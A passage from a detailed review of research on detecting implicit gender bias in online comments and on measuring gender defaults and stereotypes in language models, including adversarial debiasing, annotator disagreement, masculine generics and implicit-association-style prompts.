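Here p(*k*) is the share of all comments that went to person *k*, and p(*wᵢ* | *k*) is high for words that are unusually common in comments to that person. A comment that mentions Canada gets a high value for an addressee whose commenters often mention Canada. The adversary tries to reproduce these probabilities from the vector *h*(*x*) that an encoder computes for comment *x*. Meanwhile, the encoder and the gender classifier learn to minimise the average over all comments of

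CE(*c*(*h*(*x*)), *y*) + KL(adv(*h*(*x*)), *U*)

CE is the error of the gender classifier *c* when the addressee's true gender is *y*. KL measures how far the adversary's prediction is from *U*, the distribution that gives every person the same probability, so the second term is smallest when the vector contains no information the adversary can use to identify the addressee. The two terms conflict somewhat, because a vector that reveals that the addressee is a woman also lets the adversary rule out every man.

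A list of 66 terms maps explicitly gendered words to neutral ones. "Woman" and "man" become "person", "wife" and "husband" become "spouse", and a placeholder replaces the addressee's first and last names.

### Tests on new people and on reported slights

Field and Tsvetkov first tested the model on comments to people who did not appear in the training data. Adding the adversary to matching raised accuracy from 56.0% to 59.7% for public figures and from 46.7% to 51.4% for politicians. They take this as a sign that the model had learned something about comments to women in general, and less about particular women. The improvement fits that interpretation, but the model was still weak. Women received 18% of the test comments to politicians, and when the model with all controls predicted a woman, it was right 19.5% of the time. For public figures, women received 64.1% of the comments, and the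 same model's predictions of a woman were right 69.0% of the time. In practice the method uses only the comments the model is most confident about, and the paper doesn't give the accuracy for those.

The other test used microaggressions, which are brief, often unintended slights such as "you're too pretty to be a computer scientist!" People had reported them to a website and tagged them by type. Field and Tsvetkov tested whether their model could distinguish 704 gender-related posts from 900 others, such as those about race, without training on these tags. They treated a prediction that the addressee was a woman as a "gender-related" label. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the number of posts of each kind.

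| Controls besides the word list | Public figures: accuracy | Public figures: F1 | Politicians: accuracy | Politicians: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 61.3 | 64.2% | 48.1 |
| Adversary | 57.9% | 62.2 | 61.5% | 53.7 |
| Matching | 55.9% | 38.9 | 50.7% | 46.9 |
| Matching and adversary | 57.0% | 50.9 | 49.9% | 56.9 |
| Random guessing | 49.8% | 46.0 | 49.8% | 46.0 |
| Always "gender-related" | 43.9% | 61.0 | 43.9% | 61.0 |
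| Always "not gender-related" | 56.1% | 0 | 56.1% | 0 |

Field and Tsvetkov describe these results as strikingly better than random, and with all controls, F1 was 5 to 11 points above random guessing. But a model can raise its F1 by labeling comments "gender-related" often, and a program that gave every comment that label would beat both fully controlled models on F1. On accuracy, the public-figures model was less than a point better than a program that never used the label, and the politicians model was worse than that program.

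It is fairer to compare how often each model predicted a woman for each kind of post, which can be calculated from the published precision and recall. The public-figures model predicted a woman for 51% of the gender-related posts and 38% of the others, a difference too large to be chance with 1,604 posts. The politicians model's figures were 75% and 70%, which is much weaker evidence. The test therefore supports the modest claim that replies to famous women share some patterns with remarks that people report as sexist. It doesn't show that the method can be used to tell whether a particular comment is biased, and it included no harmless remarks.

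Matching and the adversary also made the politicians model less accurate on this test than the word list alone. Field and Tsvetkov reply that the controls are meant to make the model's output more trustworthy, not more accurate. For example, actresses often post photos, and matching discards many of the comments on their looks. The defence is fair, but some of the discarded comments may have been biased, and the test cannot show whether matching removed a confound or part of the bias.

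### The words behind the predictions

To see what the model had learned, Field and Tsvetkov took the 500 comments it most confidently assigned to women and left out one word at a time. For public figures, the words that mattered most were "beautiful", "bellissima", "amore", "amo", "love", "linda" and "sexo". For politicians, the words were more mixed and included "force", "situation", "family", "love" and the placeholder for a husband or wife. Comments the model confidently assigned to famous women also contained more sexual words than a random sample of comments to women (0.32% of all words, compared with 0.10%).

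The emphasis on appearance is plausible, but some of these words mark gender explicitly through their endings. "Bellissima" is the feminine form of an Italian adjective, and "linda" is the feminine form of the Spanish and Portuguese word for "pretty". The English substitution list did not include either word.

The names of US states, another confound, still influenced the predictions in the training comments, although the adversary should have made them useless. Another influential term was "DINO", an insult that stands for "Democrat in name only". One comment the model picked out was "DINO I hope another real Democrat challenges you next election", a reply to a post about sexual assault on campuses. Commenters may well question women's loyalty more than men's, but women in Congress are also more likely than men to be Democrats, so an insult that only Democrats receive could help predict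 that the recipient is a woman even if commenters are not biased.

Field and Tsvetkov list further limitations. The model has no access to photos or links in the original post, and some comments are addressed to other commenters. Women and men may also attract different commenters, which would produce different replies even if no individual treated the two differently. Matching uses the original posts to choose the training comments, but the finished model's only input is the comment, so it gives "UR hot!" the same score whether the post was "I love tennis!" or "Do I look ok?" Field and Tsvetkov acknowledge that a program for judging individual comments should also take the post into account.

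### Training on human labels

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) kept human labels but asked more precise questions. It was motivated by sentences such as "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which implies that women are less qualified. For each of 44,671 social media posts, three crowd workers answered whether the post could offend anyone, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote what the post implied about it. Two workers gave the same answer about offensiveness 76% of the time, and Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51.

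A version of GPT-2 trained on these answers recognised offensive posts with an F1 of 78.8, but did poorly at stating what a post implied. The posts concern many social groups, and a large share come from hate sites and forums for offensive jokes, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model detects implicit gender bias.

Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, assembled the collection of reported microaggressions that Field and Tsvetkov later used as a test. Three annotators who knew the research sorted 200 of them into four themes, such as attributing a stereotype to someone or denying their experience. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.46 (on the same scale as α). Breitfeller and colleagues argue that microaggressions are therefore not too subjective to label, since agreement is similar for other difficult language tasks.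 However, the annotators were sorting remarks that someone had already reported, and did not have to pick them out from ordinary comments.

To find new examples of microaggressions, Breitfeller and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how offensive they found Reddit comments, because they considered it infeasible to train the workers to identify microaggressions. The researchers then trained one classifier to predict offensiveness and another to predict which comments would offend women and non-binary people more than men. Of the 120 comments they finally checked by hand, 13 were microaggressions, compared with 6 of 200 random comments. The two classifiers did about equally well, possibly because some sexist remarks offended men more than women.

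An existing tool for detecting toxic language would have missed most such remarks. It gave "So you make the coffee and he does the work?" a toxicity score of 0.07 out of 1. The remarks people report differ from those they encounter online. Attributed stereotypes made up 53% of the reported gender-related examples but 3% of the 19 found on Reddit, where objectification was the most common kind. This difference is another reason for caution about Field and Tsvetkov's test, which compared Facebook comments with remarks that people had remembered and reported.

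Context also matters to human judges. *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) studied condescension of all kinds, using Reddit replies that quoted an earlier comment and called it condescending. Annotators agreed fairly well (κ = 0.593), perhaps because they could read the accusation. On realistic data, a classifier given only the quoted words had an F1 of 65.0, averaged over the two classes. Adding the text before the quotation raised it to 68.4. The task remains hard. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) reported an F1 of 52.8 for detecting language that patronises vulnerable groups.

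### Language models as detectors

A large language model can classify a comment using written instructions, without thousands of labelled examples, but the result depends heavily on how those instructions define bias. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can classify passages for which counting gendered words fails, such as one about a boy and "his mother", in which male and female words cancel out. But the model classified this harmless passage as biased toward men, apparently because the patient in it is a boy. The model was instructed to consider how often words such as "he" and "she" occur.

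Fuchs, Noltenius and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sexism in US Elections*, had GPT-4 sort election tweets into six categories, including covert sexism, stereotyping and no sexism. GPT-4 chose an accepted category for 51% of 300 tweets. The two people who first labelled the tweets also agreed poorly with each other (κ = 0.394). The sample was unusually hard because two versions of the GPT-4 procedure had disagreed on half of the tweets.

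Newer models do better on the simpler question of whether a comment is sexist. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each one. GPT-5.6 Terra reached an average F1 of 79.9, compared with 77.1 for AraBERT, a much smaller model trained on those labels.

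The models had similar scores but made opposite mistakes. AraBERT and another small model missed generalisations about women inside longer stories, and comments that prescribed or praised traditional roles. GPT-5.6 Terra found more of the sexist comments but also flagged many that the annotators had labelled as not sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged, and 35 of them were religious or modesty advice, such as a comment that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist. A reader from another culture might consider them sexist, which is the difficulty with labels that Field and Tsvetkov had in mind.

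### Whether people can label implicit bias

The annotators in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study disagreed about 34% of the comments. GPT-5.6 Terra and the small models were wrong on 30–45% of these, compared with 9–23% of the comments on which everyone agreed. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found the same pattern in four other labelling tasks, where disagreement among the annotators predicted a model's agreement with them better than their demographic group did. When annotators split two to one, a different third annotator could have reversed the "correct" answer, so some of the models' errors depend on who did the labelling.

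Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators seem to have disagreed because they had stable but different thresholds for sexism, not because they were careless. They correctly labelled 98.3% of the clear cases hidden among the comments, and when they saw a comment a second time, they gave the same answer 93.4% of the time. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. In a collection of English tweets that *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) analysed, the share of tweets an annotator called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% across 348 annotators, although each group of six had read different tweets.

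In *Are Compliments Bad Now?*, Lagos Rojas, Genç and colleagues (2026) asked 141 people and seven language models to rate ten workplace dialogues for microaggressions. People's judgements varied with their gender and with whether they had experienced microaggressions themselves. People also paid more attention to the particular situation, while the models tended to match a remark to a general type of harm. Lagos Rojas and colleagues conclude that researchers should preserve the different readings rather than reduce them to a single correct label.

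Labelling can also be easier when people compare texts. In *Fifty Shades of Bias* (2023), annotators saw four statements at a time and chose the most and least biased, so they did not need a shared threshold for bias. For *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), three people judged gender stereotyping in pairs of stories. Their agreement (κ) was 0.66 in English and 0.69 in Hindi, higher than in any of the single-comment studies above.

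These results support Breitfeller and colleagues' view that people can label some implicit bias consistently. They don't fully answer Field and Tsvetkov, because annotators who all consider a biased remark normal will agree that it is harmless. Comparing replies to women and men could still expose this shared bias, if researchers control for confounds.

Field and Tsvetkov's model picked out the comment "You do not belong in politics", which was addressed to a politician. An annotator can judge whether that sentence is sexist as written, but not whether women receive it more often than men who post similar things. The model is meant to estimate that difference, but even a reliable estimate would not show whether this commenter would have written the same to a man.

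## Which gender models assign when the text gives no clue

Field and Tsvetkov looked for traces of gender in comments without gendered words. In *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) also tried to remove those traces. Their test, UnStereoEval, uses sentences such as "We appreciate that he's here", in which the other words have almost no association with either gender. It compares the probabilities a language model gives to the "he" and "she" versions. The researchers expected models to prefer neither version when the sentence contained no stereotype.

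### Scoring words, sentences and models

The score for a word depends on how often it occurs near each pronoun. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*w*, *g*) = log [ p(*w*, *g*) / (p(*w*) p(*g*)) ]

Here p(*w*, *g*) is the probability that the word *w* and the pronoun *g* occur within the same ten-word window, and p(*w*) and p(*g*) are their separate probabilities. The word's score is

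*δ*(*w*) = PMI(*w*, "she") − PMI(*w*, "he")

A positive score means the word leans female. Belem and colleagues took the counts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. "Time", "good" and "work" score close to zero, while "dormitory" leans slightly female and "decision" slightly male.

A program keeps a sentence only if every word's score is within a threshold *η* of zero. Suppose "appreciate" scores 0.1 (an invented figure) and no other word in the example is further from zero. The sentence passes even at the strictest threshold, 0.5.

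The fairness score is the percentage of sentence pairs on which the model is neutral, meaning that

|log₁₀ p(version with "she") − log₁₀ p(version with "he")| ≤ 0.217

Since 10^0.217 is about 1.65, one version can be up to 1.65 times as probable as the other before the pair counts as biased. If a model gives "We appreciate that he's here" a probability of two in a billion and the version with "she" one in a billion, the base-10 logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 0.301, so the pair counts as biased. On this pair, 22 of the 28 models tested gave the "he" version a higher probability.

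ChatGPT wrote most of the test sentences, in three lengths, using a set of 500 words with scores near zero. Six people checked a sample and, on average, judged 97% of the sentences neutral. Belem and colleagues also filtered WinoBias, a coreference test built on occupations, and a similar test called Winogender.

### What the models preferred

On the shortest of the new sentences, the models were neutral in only 9% to 41% of pairs. Filtering at a threshold of 0.65 changed these figures by at most 1.33 percentage points. A small change is unsurprising because the filter removed only 16% of the sentences, which already consisted mostly of neutral words. The filter removed 55% of Winogender, and the share of neutral pairs there rose for 23 of the 28 models, in one case by almost 12 points. Stereotyped words may therefore explain part of the preference on Winogender, but only 107 pairs remained,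 and chance alone could move a model's figure by several points.

The table shows which pronoun six of the larger models favoured at the strictest threshold. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model favoured "she" minus the percentage in which it favoured "he".

| Model | Short new sentences | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 30B | +57.5 | −72.0 | −56.5 |
| OLMo 7B | +47.6 | −71.5 | −66.7 |
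| Pythia 12B | +21.2 | −55.4 | −46.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | −27.4 | −64.5 | −42.0 |
| OPT 6.7B | −50.5 | −62.4 | −46.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −51.6 | −63.4 | −53.6 |

All 28 models favoured the male version by at least 40 points on WinoBias and Winogender. Results varied between models on the short sentences, and several models strongly favoured "she".

### Whether word frequency explains the preference

Belem and colleagues argue that a model trained to reproduce its training text should have no preference once the words in a sentence are neutral. This doesn't follow, because PMI divides by p(*g*) and so ignores how common each pronoun is. For a sentence with one scored word, Bayes' rule gives

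p("he" | *w*) / p("she" | *w*) = [p("he") / p("she")] × [p(*w* | "he") / p(*w* | "she")]

If *δ*(*w*) = 0, the last fraction equals 1, but p("he")/p("she") remains. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text, a model that reproduces the text perfectly prefers "he" by two to one and fails the test. Even a split of 63% to 37% counts as biased.

The filter also checks words one at a time, so five words that each score −0.2 all pass at a threshold of 0.5. If they contribute independently and the logarithms are natural, together they favour "he" by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

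Small gender leanings are common. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) compared the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models with human ratings of how concrete each term is. In every model, more abstract terms leaned more male. The correlation was weak, −0.174 on average, but it held across nearly all subject areas, even when words for people were excluded. Verbs and adverbs also leaned male compared with nouns for physical things. A filter that removes only strongly gendered words would leave most of this pattern in place.

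Neither explanation accounts for the models that favoured "she" in the short sentences. Of two Pythia models trained on the same text, the one with 1.4 billion parameters favoured "he" by 61 points and the one with 2.8 billion favoured "she" by 54. At least half of the short sentences begin with the pronoun, so a model's tendency to open a text with "He" or "She" affects many pairs, which may be why the results vary so much. In WinoBias, the pronoun typically comes after nine other words.

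Belem and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the sentences and suggest that the models' preferences may not be a simple effect of the training data. That is reasonable for the short sentences, but pronoun frequency could still explain much of the male preference on the other two tests. A model that only copies this frequency can still do harm, because it will write most people of unspecified gender as male.

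### Separating a default from a stereotype

A male default is a preference for the masculine whatever the sentence is about, whereas a stereotype makes the preference depend on the content. A simple way to write this is

preference for masculine in sentence *x* = *b* + *s*(*x*)

where *b* is the default and *s*(*x*) is the effect of the content. Deleting stereotyped words brings *s*(*x*) closer to zero but leaves *b* unchanged, because the default doesn't come from any particular word in the sentence. Counterfactual data augmentation is a more direct remedy, since adding a swapped copy to the original training text makes "he" and "she" equally common.

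*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' default gender separately from the effect of stereotypes, for 24 models in 30 European languages. In Slovak, for example, "I am emotional" must be either "Som emotívny" (masculine) or "Som emotívna" (feminine). For each of 16 stereotypes, the researchers scored how strongly a model preferred the masculine versions, from 0 to 1. They estimated the default by averaging the scores for seven stereotypes about women and seven about men, then measured how far each stereotype's score departed from it.

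Suppose a model's masculine rate is 0.80 for sentences about leadership and 0.60 for sentences about emotions. Its default is then the average, 0.70, and the stereotype effect is 0.10 in each direction. A tester who looked only at the emotion sentences would see a preference for the masculine and might conclude that the model had avoided the stereotype.

Rowe and colleagues found that the strongest stereotypes were of women as beautiful, empathetic and neat, and of men as leaders and as strong, tough and professional. According to them, models default to masculine forms because these are more common in training text and often need fewer tokens, the word fragments that a model predicts one at a time.

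A strong default to male can override a stereotype. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models on pictures of people whose gender was unclear. The models labelled hairdressers male 88–97% of the time, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. The default and stereotypes can also both influence results. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), image generators drew men 93.0% of the time for male-dominated professions and 22.5% of the time for female-dominated ones. They drew men 68.3% of the time for professions without a strong stereotype, which is an estimate of the default alone.

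Post-training may weaken the masculine default. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) measured which gender models gave to professions when the source sentence contained no clue. Two models that were not trained to follow instructions used the masculine about 85% of the time. TowerInstruct, which was, used the feminine about 25% of the time.

### Masculine generics in French

Some languages build the male default into their grammar. A French speaker can call a mixed group of students "les étudiants", a masculine plural supposed to include women. Linguists call this a masculine generic. Experiments suggest that it isn't neutral. English speakers who read about groups such as beauticians or politicians pictured women or men according to the stereotype, but French and German speakers tended to picture men even in stereotypically female roles.

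In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) measured how often chat models use masculine generics when answering ordinary questions in French. They compiled a list of 16,652 French nouns for people and removed questions about specific individuals. They then gave six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, 10,000 prompts without masculine generics and 4,556 prompts with them.

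On average, 27.57% of answers contained a masculine generic when the prompt had none, compared with 78.55% when the prompt had one. The 27.57% figure understates how often models default to the masculine, because many answers didn't mention people. Among those that did, the rate was roughly 69–76%. Inclusive forms such as "il ou elle" (he or she) made up less than 1% of the nouns for people. Neutral nouns, chiefly "personne" (person), were more common.

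The models were not clearly worse than people. In one collection of human-written answers, fewer responses contained masculine generics than in any model's output, but the generics made up a larger share of the nouns referring to people (64.8%, versus 54–59% for the models). The models seem to have learned an ordinary convention of written French. A filter for stereotyped words would not detect it, since "les étudiants" contains no stereotype about students. Doyen and Todirascu suggest rewriting masculine generics in the training text and warn users that their wording influences the answer.

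### Missing female characters in animal stories

English lets a writer leave a character's gender unstated, so a model writing about a talking animal can make it male, female or neither. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river" or names another place. They varied the animal and the setting and collected 23,800 short stories. A program then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

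Only 513 stories (2.2%) had a female animal, compared with 9,673 (40.6%) that had a male one. In the rest, the model used "it" or repeated the animal's name, and almost never used "they". The bottom row of the table shows how 1,327 people completed a nearly identical story. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out animals without a gender.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
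|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The survey used only the river setting, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, of which 31.6% had a male animal and 2.8% a female one. The models created about a fifth fewer male characters than the survey respondents did, but almost four fifths fewer female ones. The respondents were readers of a data journalism site and may not be typical. But *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) also cites an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals outnumber female ones by only about two to one, compared with nearly nineteen to one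 in the generated stories.

The stories contain a stereotype as well as a default. More than half of the female animals were cats, while only 8 of 3,400 bears were female. Even so, when GPT-5.1 gave a cat a gender, it was more often male than female.

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender in ambiguous cases to protect against bias. They believe this neutrality hides the problem, because female characters disappear while male ones remain. The figures support their warning against treating neutral language as proof of fairness, but do not show that neutrality caused the imbalance. OLMo avoided gender most often and came closest to the human ratio, while GPT-5.1 avoided it least and had one of the most lopsided ratios. Researchers would have to compare versions of the same model before and after post-training to identify the cause.

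### When models favour female writers

Models don't always default to male. For *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a young child, with spelling mistakes. One sentence in each pair fitted a stereotype of girls and the other a stereotype of boys, such as doing ballet with a cousin called Sarah or playing football with a cousin called Michael. As a check, three pairs included the child's gender. The researchers asked GPT models ten times per sentence to imagine the writer's name, age and gender.

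GPT-3.5 attributed the football sentence to a female writer every time. It even chose a female writer in nine out of ten runs for a child who had drawn "a boy" as a self-portrait. Fulgu and Capraro used an index to measure how often the answers departed from the stereotype, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). For sentences associated with boys, the index was 0.535 for GPT-3.5, 0.312 for GPT-4 and 0.250 for GPT-4o. For sentences associated with girls, it was 0.050, 0.043 and 0.027, in the same order.

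Rowe and colleagues' method for separating a default from a stereotype helps interpret these numbers. The average estimates the default, and the gap estimates the strength of the stereotype. In the table, which is calculated from the indices, a non-binary writer counts as half female.

| Model | Female writers, "girl" sentences | Female writers, "boy" sentences | Average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
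| GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 53.5% | 74% | 41.5 |
| GPT-4 | 95.7% | 31.2% | 63% | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 25.0% | 61% | 72.3 |

All three models defaulted to female on this task but still followed the stereotypes. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the overall share of women moved closer to 50%, so a tester who checked only that share would have seen an improvement, even though the gap between the two kinds of sentence grew.

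The default gender also depends on the task, since GPT-4o favoured female writers here but male animals in Finkley and colleagues' stories. Some experiments on résumés also find a preference for female candidates. The result for child writers comes from only 40 sentences and one form of question, and asking a model to "imagine" a writer may encourage unexpected answers.

Fulgu and Capraro attribute the female default to post-training that promoted women in traditionally male roles but not men in traditionally female ones. When they asked GPT-3.5 about its choices, its answers sometimes mentioned "diversity", but a model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of what caused it.

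Fulgu and Capraro found a similar asymmetry when they asked GPT-4 whether it would be acceptable to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the answer was 1 in every run when the victim was a woman and averaged 3.34 when the victim was a man. The victim's gender made little difference when the question was about torture, which is less central to debates about gender equality. Post-training could explain this contrast, but they did not test a version of GPT-4 without it.

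## Word-association tests on chat models that reject stereotypes when asked

The models in the last section showed a preference when they had to give someone a gender. When asked for an opinion about women and men, however, chat models usually decline to favour either. GPT-4, for example, overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". People, too, may support equal opportunity when asked and still treat women and men differently, so psychologists developed indirect tests of bias. Researchers have since adapted the best-known one to chat models.

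### From reaction times to prompts

In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a participant sorts words by pressing one of two keys, each of which stands for two categories. In a test of gender and career, one key might first stand for female names and family words, and the other for male names and career words. The pairings then switch, so that female names share a key with career words. Psychologists infer that a participant who sorts faster with the first pairings associates women more strongly with family than with careers. Their reasoning is that people have much less control over how fast they press a key than over what they write on a questionnaire.

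The Word Embedding Association Test needs a model's vectors, which companies often keep private. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore used only the text that models produce. Their prompt lists 14 words in random order and tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one, with no other text. Seven of the words concern home life, such as "parents" and "wedding", and seven concern work, such as "salary" and "office". The score is

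bias = N(Julia, home) / N(Julia) + N(Ben, work) / N(Ben) − 1

where N(Julia) is the number of words the model gave to Julia and N(Julia, home) is the number of those that concern home life. The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype for every word, −1 if it reverses the stereotype every time, and 0 if the two names get the same mix of words. The table shows an answer in between.

| | Home words | Work words | Share that fits the stereotype |
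|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 6/10 |

The score is 0.75 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.35. Bai and colleagues get 0.29 for the same example because they divide by the seven words in each category, which does not match their printed formula.

They also print a real answer from GPT-4, which had to assign school subjects to "girl" or "boy". It assigned five humanities subjects and two sciences to "girl", and two humanities subjects and five sciences to "boy". By the formula, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Randomly assigning seven subjects to each word would produce a score at least this high about one time in seven, so a single list is weak evidence. Bai and colleagues ran each test 50 times per model and averaged the scores.

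In a companion test of decisions, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on a home topic and one on a work topic. It then recommends who should lead each workshop. The score is the share of runs in which the woman gets the stereotypical task, so 0.5 means no bias. The model has to say who should lead rather than who probably would, so that a biased answer is harder to dismiss as a description of the world.

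### GPT-4's scores on explicit and implicit tests

GPT-4 had shown almost no bias on three established benchmarks. One of them, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), includes questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two latecomers, a man and a woman, was the secretary. Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly chose "can't answer" for 99.8% of the gender questions of this kind. Another benchmark used 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, and GPT-4 said yes for 90.3% of women, 89.5% of men and 90.0% of non-binary people. On the third, it wrote about women and men in a similarly positive tone.

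The new tests gave different results. The table shows them for the three gender stereotypes about women and men: home versus career, humanities versus science, and supporting versus leading. The first three columns of figures are word-association scores, where 0 means no bias. The last three are decision scores, where 50% means no bias.

| Model | Career, words | Science, words | Power, words | Career, decisions | Science, decisions | Power, decisions |
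|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 86% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 72% | 84% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 76% | 70% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 63% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 62% | 52% | 74% |
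| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 80% | 43% | 58% |

The strongest models of the time, GPT-4 and the two Claude 3 models, followed the career stereotype almost every time. The smaller models followed it much less, or to no measurable degree. Bai and colleagues write that the science stereotype appeared in all eight models, but on this version of the prompt the three smallest models' scores were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Most of the decision scores come from 50 runs or slightly fewer, so their margin of error is up to 14 points, and GPT-4's 60% for leadership is compatible with no bias.

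The printed decisions suggest that a stereotype can enter through the backgrounds a model invents for people. In one answer, the model recommended Daniel for the workshop on "professional" because of his "extensive experience in a corporate environment", and Julia for the one on home because of her interest in home management. The model had just invented both backgrounds, but someone who read only the recommendation would find it well supported by the profiles.

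Much of GPT-4's bias against women disappeared when it was asked instead to say yes or no to one person leading one workshop. On a scale where 1 means it always said yes, it scored 0.94 for a woman leading the career workshop and 1.00 for a man. The home workshop still showed a gap, with 1.00 for a woman and 0.69 for a man. For science classes, the score was 0.91 for women and 0.18 for men, the reverse of the usual stereotype. A tester who evaluates one candidate at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears when two candidates are considered together, or find the opposite bias.

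Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to moderate its own answers, and it flagged none of those about career, science or power. This result is less damning than it sounds, because the moderation categories were harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and assigning Julia the wedding workshop falls under none of them.

Other researchers have found similar gaps between explicit and implicit measures. Yachao Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured implicit bias with prompts modelled on the IAT, and explicit bias by having models reflect on their own output, as a person might when filling in a questionnaire. The models showed mild stereotyping on the explicit measure and strong stereotyping on the implicit one. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* cites this study as evidence that methods for reducing explicit bias may leave implicit associations unchanged.

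### How much the wording changes the score

Bai and colleagues repeated the word test with two other phrasings of the instruction, and then with synonyms in place of the original words. The table shows the career scores.

| Model | First phrasing | Second phrasing | Third phrasing | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
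| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 | −0.02 |

Llama 2 Chat 70B appears unbiased with the first phrasing of the instruction and strongly biased with the third, although the two mean essentially the same thing. GPT-4 lost most of its measured bias on the career test when synonyms such as "nuptials" and "kinfolk" replaced words such as "wedding" and "relatives", but synonyms raised its score for power from 0.16 to 0.56. The career score may have fallen because the original word lists come from published psychological tests, which the models may have been trained on. A single score therefore cannot show how strongly GPT-4 associates women with the home.

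For all three stereotypes in the table of gender results, the average bias score across the eight models was above zero with every phrasing and with synonyms. But the size of the bias and the ranking of the models changed with the prompt, so a developer who wanted a favourable score could find a prompt that gave one.

### Why post-training could leave the associations in place

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models score higher because they can retain more complex associations, including some that post-training might erase from a small model. They also suggest that post-training could strengthen bias in comparisons, since it often trains a model on people's preferences between two answers. They could not test either hypothesis on models whose internals are private.

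*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog, offers a broader explanation. Post-training adds only a small number of examples compared with the text from which a model first learns. In these examples, people often tried to provoke offensive answers or chose between two responses. Post-training changes how the model responds to similar inputs. When the prompt is of an unfamiliar kind, such as a list of words to sort, the new preferences have little effect and the model's responses reflect the older associations.

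On this account, researchers should expect such gaps. To remove them, a model would have to treat women and men alike for a very large number of word pairs while keeping the associations that people want it to have. One of Jessica's examples is that yoga is associated more with women than with men, which is probably accurate in Western countries. A model also needs to know that men have historically worked outside the home more often than women, at least to answer questions about history.

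### A model that reads "black" as a colour

The most detailed evidence that post-training can widen the gap concerns race, not gender. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of Llama 3 70B that had only learned to predict text with one that had also gone through post-training. The explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. The table shows how often the answers linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons.

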